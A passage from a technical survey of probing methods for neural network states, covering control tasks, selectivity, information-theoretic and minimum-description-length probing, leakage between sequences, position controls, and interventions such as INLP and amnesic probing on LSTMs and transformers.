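| States | Real tags, linear probe | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
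| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 is 0.6 points ahead of layer 2 on accuracy but 5.4 points behind on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang offer one explanation, which is that layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so its states may make words easier to recognise. Word identity is very useful for predicting parts of speech, so probes on layer 1 could score higher without the layer representing parts of speech any better.

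Zhang and Bowman's results support this explanation. On their untrained LSTM, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the first layer to 90.5 per cent on the second. A word's immediate neighbours were easier to identify from the first layer, while more distant words tended to be easier to identify from the second. The advantage of lower layers can therefore come from the architecture alone.

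Layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective than layer 1 because words are harder to memorise from it. Its accuracy is 6.0 points lower on the control task, but also 0.6 points lower on part-of-speech tagging. The reversal therefore does not show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better, and the companion article says that the result only reopens the question of which layer is better.

The reversal is also less general than Hewitt and Liang claim. They write that every probe was strikingly more selective on layer 2, for both heads and parts of speech. But in their results for the bilinear probe on heads, selectivity was 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Accuracy was also higher on layer 1, at 89.7 per cent against 84.5.

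Selectivity also distinguishes layer 2 from the untrained LSTM. An MLP predicted parts of speech with 97.0 per cent accuracy from layer 2 and 97.1 per cent from the untrained LSTM, which might suggest that layer 2 had learned nothing about them, but its selectivity was 8.8 on layer 2 and only 1.6 on the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on layer 2 can't rely on word identity to the same extent and must use something that the network has learned. This claim is too strong for the MLP, which still predicted 88.2 per cent of the control tags from layer 2. The linear probe supports it better, because it was slightly more accurate on layer 2 than on the untrained LSTM despite memorising far fewer control tags.

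### Memorised words and information in use

Control accuracy measures how well a probe can recognise word types from the states and memorise a label for each. Selectivity, the real accuracy minus the control accuracy, makes the real score easier to interpret, but a high value does not rule out other shortcuts. The LSTM with untrained recurrent weights had a selectivity of 20.6 with a linear probe. Its states still contained ELMo's trained word vectors and information about nearby words, and a probe can use both to predict real tags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes of their own untrained LSTM memorised combinations of words. Such memorisation does not help with a control task that labels each word without regard to its neighbours.

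The method has nevertheless become common. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, used it to check an MLP probe on the language model RoBERTa. The probe scored 96 per cent on real parts of speech and 63 per cent on random ones, a difference of 33 points that they accepted as in line with earlier work. Later researchers have objected to selectivity and designed controls for sequences. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, shuffles whole series of labels between inputs.

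Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list control tasks among the standards for probing research, but separately call for tests of whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Selectivity can't show this, because it compares two probe accuracies that are both computed from recorded states and labels, without the network's output.

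## Objections to selectivity, and controls for sequences, 2020 to 2026

Selectivity makes sense only if finding a label in the state differs from learning the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that there is no such difference. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the label:

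```
I(s ; h) = H(s) − H(s | h)
```

H(s) is the entropy of the label s in bits, and H(s | h) is the entropy that remains given the state h. A yes-or-no label with equally common answers, such as parity, has an entropy of 1 bit.

A probe provides a lower bound on this information. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p on new data, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. Apart from sampling error, the cross-entropy can't be lower than H(s | h). If a probe always gives the correct parity a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy is 0.15 bits, so the state holds at least 0.85 bits about parity. A probe that gives the correct parity a probability of 0.99 raises the bound to 0.99 bits. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, which contradicts the advice to keep probes small.

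Their second argument uses the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information to it. An LSTM with fixed weights computes its state at step t from the inputs up to that step, so:

```
I(s_t ; h_t) ≤ I(s_t ; x_1, …, x_t)
```

The two sides are equal if different inputs always produce different states. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, and it is as plausible for random weights as for trained ones. If it holds, training adds no information about parts of speech to an LSTM's states, and the probe measures only how easy the information is to extract.

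The assumption ignores the limited precision of computers, as they acknowledge. For example, the two-unit parity network with w = 3 shrinks the difference between nearby states at every symbol. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, two strings with the same parity become indistinguishable after about 20 further symbols, so the network retains only their parity.

### Why ease of extraction matters

An LSTM's gates and output layer receive h only as weighted sums of its entries, so a quantity that a linear probe can read from h is directly available to them. Mutual information doesn't measure this availability. In the ideal bracket cell, c and h hold the same information about depth, but a linear probe reads it much better from c. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the network can't use a quantity, because an LSTM can still combine quantities nonlinearly over later steps or layers.

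The experiments of Pimentel and colleagues also measured ease of extraction. They probed BERT, a transformer language model, and compared its states with vectors that depended only on the current word. In theory, BERT's states hold at least as much information as these vectors, because the states also determine the word. Yet the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the probes must have failed to extract some of the information in BERT's states. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a more formal definition of ease of extraction.

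Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between the state and the probe by rewriting the cross-entropy:

```
cross-entropy = H(s) − I(s ; h) + KL
```

The KL divergence is the gap between the probe's predictions and the best predictions that the state allows. A low cross-entropy can come from more information in the state or from a smaller gap, which has been interpreted as the probe learning the task. When researchers compare two networks, the one whose states hold less information can therefore get the better score. But the gap is never negative, so even a good probe can't make a state seem to hold more information than it does.

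Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that selectivity and the comparison with word vectors are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the state, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task the label depends on the word, and the state usually identifies the word. An MLP predicted most of those labels from ELMo's states, which would be impossible if the labels and states were independent.

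The experiment doesn't support the claim either. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations by both criteria, and the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion were about as weakly correlated with each other.

### Measuring effort in bits

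Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. They imagine that Alice has the recorded states and their labels, while Bob has only the states. Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and the total is the codelength. One way to do this is the online code:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a kind of probe, its starting weights and its training procedure.
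2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, which costs log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses the probe to send the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

```
L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their states)
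```

Here p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels, and S is the number of blocks. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code because it predicts the early blocks well.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two networks, A and B. For simplicity, each probe gives the same probability to every correct label in a block.

| Block | Labels | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
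|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | no probe | 100.0 | no probe | 100.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.90 | 15.2 | 0.60 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.95 | 22.2 | 0.80 | 96.6 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.95 | 37.0 | 0.95 | 37.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 174.4 | | 307.3 |

The two probes do equally well on the last block, so an ordinary test after training might not distinguish the networks. Their codelengths differ because B's probe needed more examples to reach that level. Zhang and Bowman had seen a similar difference when they reduced the labelled data used to probe their untrained LSTM.

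Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights as well as the labels. Training removes units that would add more to the code's length than they save. A probe on ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. After training, the two layers had 55 and 35 units for real parts of speech, but 272 and 260 for control tags.

The table compares the online codelength with selectivity for a probe of this size. The selectivities are calculated from the accuracies, and the codelengths are in thousands of bits.

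| ELMo states | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Selectivity | Codelength, real | Codelength, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 75 per cent more bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe configurations. Accuracy was misleadingly higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the probe's random seed, while their ranking by codelength was stable across five seeds.

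Layer 2 has the higher selectivity, but layer 1 has the shorter codelength for real tags. The two measures disagree because selectivity subtracts a control score, not because codelength is measured in bits. Subtracting the real codelength from the control codelength also puts layer 2 ahead, since the difference is 602,000 bits on layer 2 and 419,000 on layer 1. The codelength for real tags measures how easy the tags are to learn from a layer, whereas subtracting a control score also raises a layer's result when it makes words harder to recognise.

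Codelength also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger corpus, part-of-speech probes scored 97.8 per cent on ELMo's first layer, with a codelength of 192,000 bits. On a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above them, they scored 95.7 per cent, with a codelength of 294,000 bits. In one case, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was shorter on the random version of layer 2 than on the trained one (54,300 bits against 56,800), although the online code was shorter on the trained layer.

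A codelength depends on the kind of probe, the number of labels and the block sizes, so codelengths are comparable only when these are the same. A codelength also reflects how hard it is to train a probe from scratch, whereas the network's own gates are already trained.

### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang held that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. If so, accuracy on the control task should stay about the same when the network changes. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the control task for parts of speech on GPT-2, a transformer language model, before and after replacing its trained weights with random ones.

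One of their three methods was prompting, which places a series of trained vectors before the text and reads the answer from GPT-2's prediction of the next token, without a separate classifier. GPT-2's weights stay fixed.

| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 35.76 | 40.81 |
| MLP probe | 69.58 | 45.71 | 24.43 |
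| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 | 19.80 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods, and accuracy with prompting dropped almost to the 6.58 per cent obtained by always predicting the most common tag. A probe must learn the random tags itself, which it can do only if it can identify the words from the states. Hewitt and Liang had already found a smaller effect of this kind in ELMo, where the same linear probe predicted fewer control tags correctly from layer 2 than from layer 1.

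Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity on the trained network but the best by the random-network test, because it could learn hardly any real tags from random GPT-2 (13.14 per cent, against 12.58 for the most common tag). Li and colleagues prefer the random-network test. However, the two tests check for different shortcuts, and prompting can memorise many word labels when the network is trained (74.48 per cent). Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same states, where the words are equally easy to recognise.

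### Neighbouring states and leaked labels

Splitting data randomly by step is especially risky when probing recurrent networks. When the forget gate is close to one and little new information is added, the cell state c barely changes from one step to the next, so a probe can score well by matching test states to nearly identical training states from the same sequence.

Suppose a recording has 100 sequences of 50 steps, and a coin toss for each sequence sets the label of all its steps. The labels are then independent of the network's states. If a random fifth of the steps go into the test set, about 96 per cent of test steps have an immediate neighbour in the training set. If the states of each sequence stay close together and have at least 100 entries, a linear probe can usually fit all 100 tosses and will score close to 100 per cent on the test set. If each sequence goes entirely into either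 the training set or the test set, the expected score is 50 per cent.

*Refit the Probe*, a study of networks that include LSTMs and GRUs, assigns 80 per cent of the sequences to training before separating them into steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which studies transformers that write out their reasoning, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) likewise keep all the states for a question together because, they note, states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. The online code needs the same precaution, since a block boundary in the middle of a sequence lets the probe train on near-copies of the states that follow.

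### Two slow series with nothing in common

A label and a state can also match by chance because both change slowly. Suppose one entry of the state and an unrelated label each take the value + or − at random and keep it for 100 steps. A recording of 1,000 steps might contain these values:

| Steps (hundreds) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State entry | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | − |
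| Label | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | + | − | − |

The two series agree in eight blocks out of ten, so a probe on this entry scores 80 per cent, and the correlation is 0.6. The recording contains only ten independent values of each series, and random values would agree in at least eight blocks or at most two about 11 per cent of the time. Agreement in two blocks is as useful as agreement in eight because the probe can reverse the sign. If the 1,000 steps were independent, a correlation of 0.6 would be about 19 standard errors from zero.

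More entries make this worse. With 20 unrelated entries of this kind, a linear probe can almost always fit all ten blocks exactly. A random split by step would then give a test score of 100 per cent, because every block has steps in both the training and test sets. Holding out the last two blocks would be better, but random guessing would still get both right a quarter of the time. The margin of error should therefore be calculated from the number of independent stretches or sequences, not the number of steps.

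Shifting the labels in time is a way to test such a match. The researcher moves the whole label series by some number of steps, wraps the end round to the beginning, and fits the probe again. This keeps the slowness of the labels but breaks their alignment with the states. The example has nine possible shifts by whole blocks:

| Shift in steps | 0 (real) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
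|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks that agree | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Labels shifted by 300 steps fit as well as the real labels, and so do labels shifted by 900 steps after a change of sign. The real score is therefore unremarkable. A shift must be long compared with the time over which the label changes, because moving these labels by only ten steps would leave at least 90 per cent of them unchanged.

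A more persistent problem arises with seasonal labels, such as the soil moisture and snow depth that Lees and colleagues predicted from an LSTM's cell states. If two cells follow smooth yearly cycles and the second peaks a quarter of a year after the first, weighted sums of the two can produce any smooth yearly cycle. For example, 0.87 times the first plus 0.50 times the second peaks a month after the first. A probe can therefore predict any label with such a cycle, even if the network responds only to the time of year.

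Shifting the labels reveals when a probe has fit only the yearly cycle, because the shifted labels keep that cycle and the control probe fits them equally well. A test on new years would miss this because the cycle repeats. After finding this, the researcher can subtract the average for each calendar day and probe for what remains.

### Position as a shortcut

Position in a sequence can predict a label, just as the time of year can. In a bracket string, the depth is even after an even number of symbols and odd after an odd number. A probe for whether the depth is even could therefore score 100 per cent on a network that only tracks whether the position is even. Position predicts the depth itself less well, but still better than guessing, because every balanced string starts and ends at depth zero.

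*Refit the Probe* controls for this by giving each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. The swap preserves how the labels develop over time and how common each label is at each position, but breaks the link between a sequence and its own labels. The tests covered three tasks, with control probes for each architecture and layer:

| Task | Uniform guessing | Position alone | Control probes, range of means |
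|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a string of bits | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% |
| Bracket depth from 0 to 10 | 9.1% | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% |
| Order of three objects after a series of moves | 16.7% | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% |

The control probes never did noticeably better than a guess based on position, so the proper baseline for depth is 24 per cent, not 9 per cent. Probes on the real labels reached 100 per cent for depth and at least 99.97 per cent for parity.

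This control rules out position and leakage between sequences as explanations for the high scores, but it doesn't replace Hewitt and Liang's control task, because it can't show how much a probe can memorise. The swapped labels have no consistent relation to the inputs, so nothing the probe memorises from the training sequences helps with new ones. Even a very large MLP would stay at the baseline.

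Mehrafarin and Konstas used two other controls for position. They labelled each state by whether copying it into another run of the model led to the right answer, which happens more often for states early in the chain. Their "origin" control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by working out the position. Their "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in different chains, so a probe can predict them only from the success rate at each position.

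They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Probes could partly recover position, but position explained little of the real score. The real probe beat the within-position control on all 25 tasks for both models. However, a probe that only recognised easy questions would pass both controls, because both break the link between a question and its success rate. Shifting labels within each chain would test for this, since it leaves each question's success rate unchanged.

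The result of the origin control also depends on the kind of probe. A linear probe may fail to decode the concentric position code that Lee and colleagues report for some GRUs, so an MLP probe may still be able to use position even when a linear probe scores low on this control.

### Control tasks when the inputs are not words

Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns each word a fixed random label. For other kinds of sequence, a researcher has to assign the labels to something else that a probe might recognise, such as the last few symbols, the position, or a sensor reading rounded to one of a few dozen values. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

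If the key is only the current symbol, a bracket string has two keys, and almost any probe could learn their random labels. Using the last eight symbols gives up to 256 keys, which is a more useful test. Using the last 20 gives up to about a million, most of which would probably never occur in training, so every probe would fail. If a numerical label changes slowly, the control's random values should change slowly too. Otherwise, their faster changes alone will make the control harder than the real task.

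A researcher can also choose test cases on which known shortcuts fail. In one experiment in *Refit the Probe*, the probe had to identify, just after a closing bracket, which of two types the innermost open bracket was. The test used only cases in which the open bracket had appeared at least eight symbols earlier. A probe given only the current symbol scored 49.6 per cent, and one given only the position scored 49.9 per cent. But a probe given counts of each symbol so far, and no network state, scored 75.5 per cent.

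The study therefore built a test set in which cases with different answers had the same counts and the same last four symbols, so a probe using only these features scored exactly 50 per cent. On this set, linear probes on the third layer scored 96.1 per cent for transformers trained to predict the bracket type and 54.3 per cent for those trained to predict the depth. Both groups had the same inputs and test positions, so the difference came from what the networks had learned.

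## Whether the network uses what a probe reads, 2018 to 2026

A present-tense English verb must agree with its subject in number. In "the boys near the car greet", a network must retain the information that "boys" is plural while it processes "car", a singular noun that could lead it to predict "greets". Researchers call such a noun an attractor. Two teams studied how an LSTM handles agreement, using a language model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units. The model passes on a sentence if it gives the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong form. Both teams changed the network's state and observed the effect on its verb predictions.

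### Correcting the state with a probe's error

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, first trained probes to predict the verb's number from h, c and the gates. Probes on the second layer's c were right 91 per cent of the time when the network chose the correct verb, but only 65 per cent when it chose the wrong one.

The encoding also changed over time. Probes trained on states at the subject did poorly on later states, whereas probes trained on states between the subject and the verb worked throughout that span. A probe fitted at one step can therefore fail at another even when the state still contains the number. For sentences the network got wrong, probe accuracy was already lower at the subject and fell below chance after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that these states no longer contain the information, but a two-way probe that does clearly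 worse than chance is picking up some information, most likely the attractor's number.

Since the trouble seemed to start at the subject, they intervened there:

1. Run the network up to and including the subject, then pause it.
2. Apply a probe to each of four vectors, h and c in both layers, and compare its prediction with the correct number.
3. Move each vector a little in the direction that reduces the probe's error.
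4. Let the network read the rest of the sentence without further edits.

For a logistic-regression probe with weights w, the third step is:

```
h' = h − η (p − y) w
```

Here p is the probability that the probe gives to "plural", y is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and η scales the step. Giulianelli and colleagues used η = 0.5. If the subject is singular and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.7, h moves by −0.35w.

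The network's accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on 41 ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on 369 nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The first gain amounts to only three more correct verbs. The second amounts to 18, which is better evidence.

The edit also made probes on later states more accurate, including probes on the gates, which had not been edited. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network originally gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the edit, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability, while its predictions for the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed.

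This shows that the network responds to a push along the probe's direction, but not that it normally relies on that direction. The push follows the probe's weights, and as Haufe and colleagues showed, those weights also cancel unrelated signals. In their two-cell example, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, and the probe for s has weights (1, −1). Adding δ to x1 and subtracting δ from x2 changes the cells as much as raising s by 2δ and lowering d by δ would. A random push of the same size would have been a useful comparison. *Refit the Probe* also cites a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, who found that an edit can change the output through a normally dormant pathway.

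### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, removed parts of the state instead of correcting it. They fixed the activation of each of the 1,300 units at zero in turn and tested the network on sets of 600 generated sentences. Removing a unit consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the harder sentences for only two units. In the table, "small" means a loss of less than 10 per cent.

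| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100% | small | small |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0% | 48.0% | small |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2% | small | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet the guy | 99.2% | 63.7% | small |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets the guy | 91.2% | small | 54.0% |

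Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. Unit 988's input gate opens at a singular subject and lets a negative value into the cell state c. The forget gate then stays close to one until the verb, which preserves the value, and the input gate stays close to zero, which keeps the attractor from overwriting it.

The same mechanism suggests why each ablation hurts only one kind of sentence. After a plural subject, the singular unit should already be near zero, so fixing it at zero changes little. Zero is a neutral value here, but for a unit that normally sits at 0.8 it would be a strong signal, and a fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret.

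Neither unit was needed for the easy sentences, because ten other units hold the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten. Lakretz and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the network's activity at the subject, leaving out the two long-range units, and tested it on later words. When the second noun differed in number from the subject, the probe's AUROC fell to zero around that noun, meaning its predictions were reliably wrong. This may well explain why the probes of Giulianelli and colleagues scored below chance.

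The long-range units nearly always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues observed this only informally and suspect that the short-range units interfered. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a similar result in an LSTM trained to restore missing suffixes in Basque, whose states largely contained the information needed for the right suffix even when it chose a wrong one. A network can therefore hold the right value in a form that a probe reads correctly and still act on a competing signal.

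Lakretz and colleagues also used a linear probe to find the units that control the number units. They trained it to predict how many grammatical phrases were open at each word (R² = 0.85), then picked out the units with unusually large weights in the probe. Because correlated units make such weights unreliable, they ablated these units as a group, and accuracy on most of the sentences with attractors fell more than when they ablated random groups of the same size. One of these units, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb. It has very strong positive weights into the forget gates of both number units and very strong negative weights into their input gates, so the number units keep their contents while it is active. A probe score alone could not have given this much detail about where the number is stored and what protects it.

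### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether an encoder still encodes a property that can't help with its task. They trained encoders to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they trained some encoders only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They did the same for subject number and object number, using only pairs in which both subjects, or both objects, were singular. For comparison, they trained other encoders on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

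The probe was an MLP with 200 hidden units. The words that revealed the answer in its test set did not appear in its training set, so it could not memorise them. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the final state of a bidirectional LSTM.

| Property | Trained word vectors, ordinary data | Trained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, property constant |
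|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.4% | 78.4% | 63.9% | 62.9% |
| Subject number | 81.5% | 78.9% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Object number | 72.7% | 72.8% | 63.9% | 62.0% |

Holding a property constant in training made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. Much of the information came from the encoders' initial word vectors, since accuracy dropped sharply when these were random. The probe predicted tense with 82.2 per cent accuracy from a plain sum of trained word vectors, with no LSTM, even when tense was constant in training. The LSTM seems to have passed on information that training did not push it to remove.

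They also built an artificial task in which a network had to tell whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the answer. In smaller LSTMs, the probe's accuracy fell while task accuracy stayed about the same, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep irrelevant information.

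These experiments show that a probe can detect a property the network doesn't need, but not whether an encoder trained on ordinary data uses tense. To test that, a researcher has to remove tense from the state and check whether the encoder's judgements get worse.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Removing a quantity is harder than it sounds, because the state may contain it in many directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

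1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the quantity from the recorded states.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every state.
3. Fit a new probe to what is left and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always giving the most common answer.

For a yes-or-no quantity, let w₁ be the first probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, w₂ the second, and so on. The projection is:

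```
after one round:    h' = h − (w₁·h) w₁
after n rounds:     h' = h − (w₁·h) w₁ − … − (w_n·h) w_n  =  P h
                    P  = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − … − w_n w_nᵀ
```

After the first round, w₁·h' = 0 for every state, so the first probe always gives the same answer. The sum in the second line is a valid projection because each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. For a quantity with several categories, the probe has one weight vector per category, and each round removes all of them. For a numerical quantity such as bracket depth, the weights come from a regression.

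Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method by trying to remove gender from word vectors. At first, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier was 49.3 per cent accurate, but an MLP was still 85.0 per cent accurate. They expected the MLP to do better because the method guards only against linear classifiers.

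INLP can also remove too much. In the two-cell example, deleting the first probe's direction leaves a trace of s in both cells, so INLP needs a second round. That round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves nothing. This erases d along with s, so if the network then fails, the loss of d may be the reason. Deleting only the activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues would have kept d.

For a quantity with two classes, that pattern lies along the line between the class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) recommends removing only that direction. On the gender task, removing it with a single projection hid gender about as well as the 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less.

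In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used erasure to test behaviour, a method they called amnesic probing. The researcher finds the directions with INLP, deletes them while the network runs and compares the output with that of the unedited network. Deleting any directions does some damage, so the researcher also needs to compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after deleting the same number of random directions. Ravichander and colleagues had recommended caution about this kind of evidence. If a network keeps its accuracy once the information is gone, it did not need that information, but a loss of accuracy does not prove that the network needed it.

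### Refitting the probe after the deletion

A common shortcut is to delete only the direction the probe found. *Refit the Probe*, a preprint by Yuhang Jiang, shows why this can fail, using the example of a state that holds the same yes-or-no value y twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads only the first entry. Deleting its direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe stops working, but a new probe can read y from the second entry just as accurately. The network's accuracy collapses if it reads the first entry and doesn't change if it reads the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because the state still contains y.

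The effect of ablating the probe direction also depends on how the probe was trained. A ridge probe would weight the two copies of y equally, so deleting its direction would erase both. Deleting a lasso probe's direction could leave one copy intact, and with it all the information about y.

Jiang's remedy is to fit a new probe after the deletion and check that it fails. He ran this check on small four-layer LSTMs, GRUs, transformers and two versions of Mamba, a more recent recurrent design. He trained each kind of network four times on each of three tasks (parity, bracket depth and the order of three objects), for a total of 60 runs. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy after he deleted one direction was within 0.02 of the old probe's.

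He then used INLP and measured how much of the network's advantage over guessing disappeared:

```
relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)
```

A loss of 1 means the network performs at chance. On parity and object order, deleting one direction had caused a loss of at most 0.049 according to the main text, although an appendix gives 19 and 32 per cent for Mamba and the transformer on parity. Deleting the INLP directions caused far larger losses. These are the results for LSTMs and GRUs, whose layers each output 128 numbers per step. "New probe" is the accuracy of a fresh probe after 100 deletions.

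| Task | Network | New probe | Loss, 32 probe directions | Loss, 32 random | Loss, 100 probe directions | Loss, 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | LSTM | 85.9% | 0.446 | 0.000 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 64.6% | 0.597 | 0.000 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Object order | LSTM | 56.1% | 0.288 | 0.000 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| Object order | GRU | 34.9% | 0.253 | 0.000 | 0.853 | 0.028 |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 42.2% | 0.571 | 0.281 | 0.857 | 0.631 |
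| Bracket depth | GRU | 38.1% | 0.726 | 0.140 | 0.904 | 0.641 |

On parity and object order, the probe directions clearly matter more than random ones. On bracket depth, 100 random directions do so much damage that the last two columns are hard to compare. With 32 directions, the difference is clearer for the GRU than for the LSTM.

However, none of these six erasures was complete, because each reached the limit of 100 directions before a new probe fell to chance (50 per cent for parity and 17 per cent for object order). The most striking case is the LSTM on parity, where a new probe still read parity correctly 85.9 per cent of the time, although the network had lost almost all of its advantage over guessing. A new probe can adjust to what remains, but the network's later weights are fixed and may depend on the deleted directions. The loss of 0.965 therefore shows that the network used those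 directions, but doesn't show that it had lost access to parity. Jiang's objection to deleting one direction also applies to this result, and his conclusion that erasure removes the quantity from every linear probe doesn't hold for these rows.

Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models on parity, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Deleting up to 256 of their 768 directions lowered performance by 0.71 and 0.89, while random deletions of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03. These erasures were also mostly partial, since the new probe fell to chance in only four of 16 runs across both models and two tasks.

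One small Mamba network gave the opposite result. After INLP removed just 23 directions, a new probe for parity scored only 51.4 per cent, but the network still solved the task as well as before, so it didn't depend on the linearly readable parity information that INLP had removed.

### Why an LSTM needs edits to both h and c

An LSTM carries information to the next step in two vectors, the cell state c and the hidden state h, and each can restore what a researcher deletes from the other. The ideal bracket cell, for example, keeps its count in c and doesn't use h to update it, so deleting h has no effect after the current step.

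A cell can also keep a value in h. One example is a cell whose forget gate is always zero, whose other gates are always one, and whose candidate is tanh(3h). It can hold "yes" indefinitely with c = 0.978 and h = 0.752, or "no" with c = -0.978 and h = -0.752. It discards the old c at every step and computes a new one from h. The table gives c one step after each edit for a bracket cell that read another "(" at depth 3 and for this second cell holding "yes".

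| Vectors set to zero | Bracket cell, c at next step | Second cell, c at next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.978 |
| h only | 4 | 0 |
| c only | 1 | 0.978 |
| Both h and c | 1 | 0 |

A trained LSTM may contain both kinds of storage, so an edit is safe only if it changes both vectors before h reaches the output layer, the next layer or the next step's gates.

If the input keeps supplying the quantity, the researcher must repeat the erasure at every step to keep it out of the state. After both vectors have gone to zero, the bracket cell starts counting again from 1, and its value soon correlates with depth again. In a network with several layers, an unedited lower layer can also send the quantity back up, so the erasure must cover every layer that could supply it. The check with a new probe should then use states from the edited run, because a network under constant editing may reach states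 that were not in the original recording.

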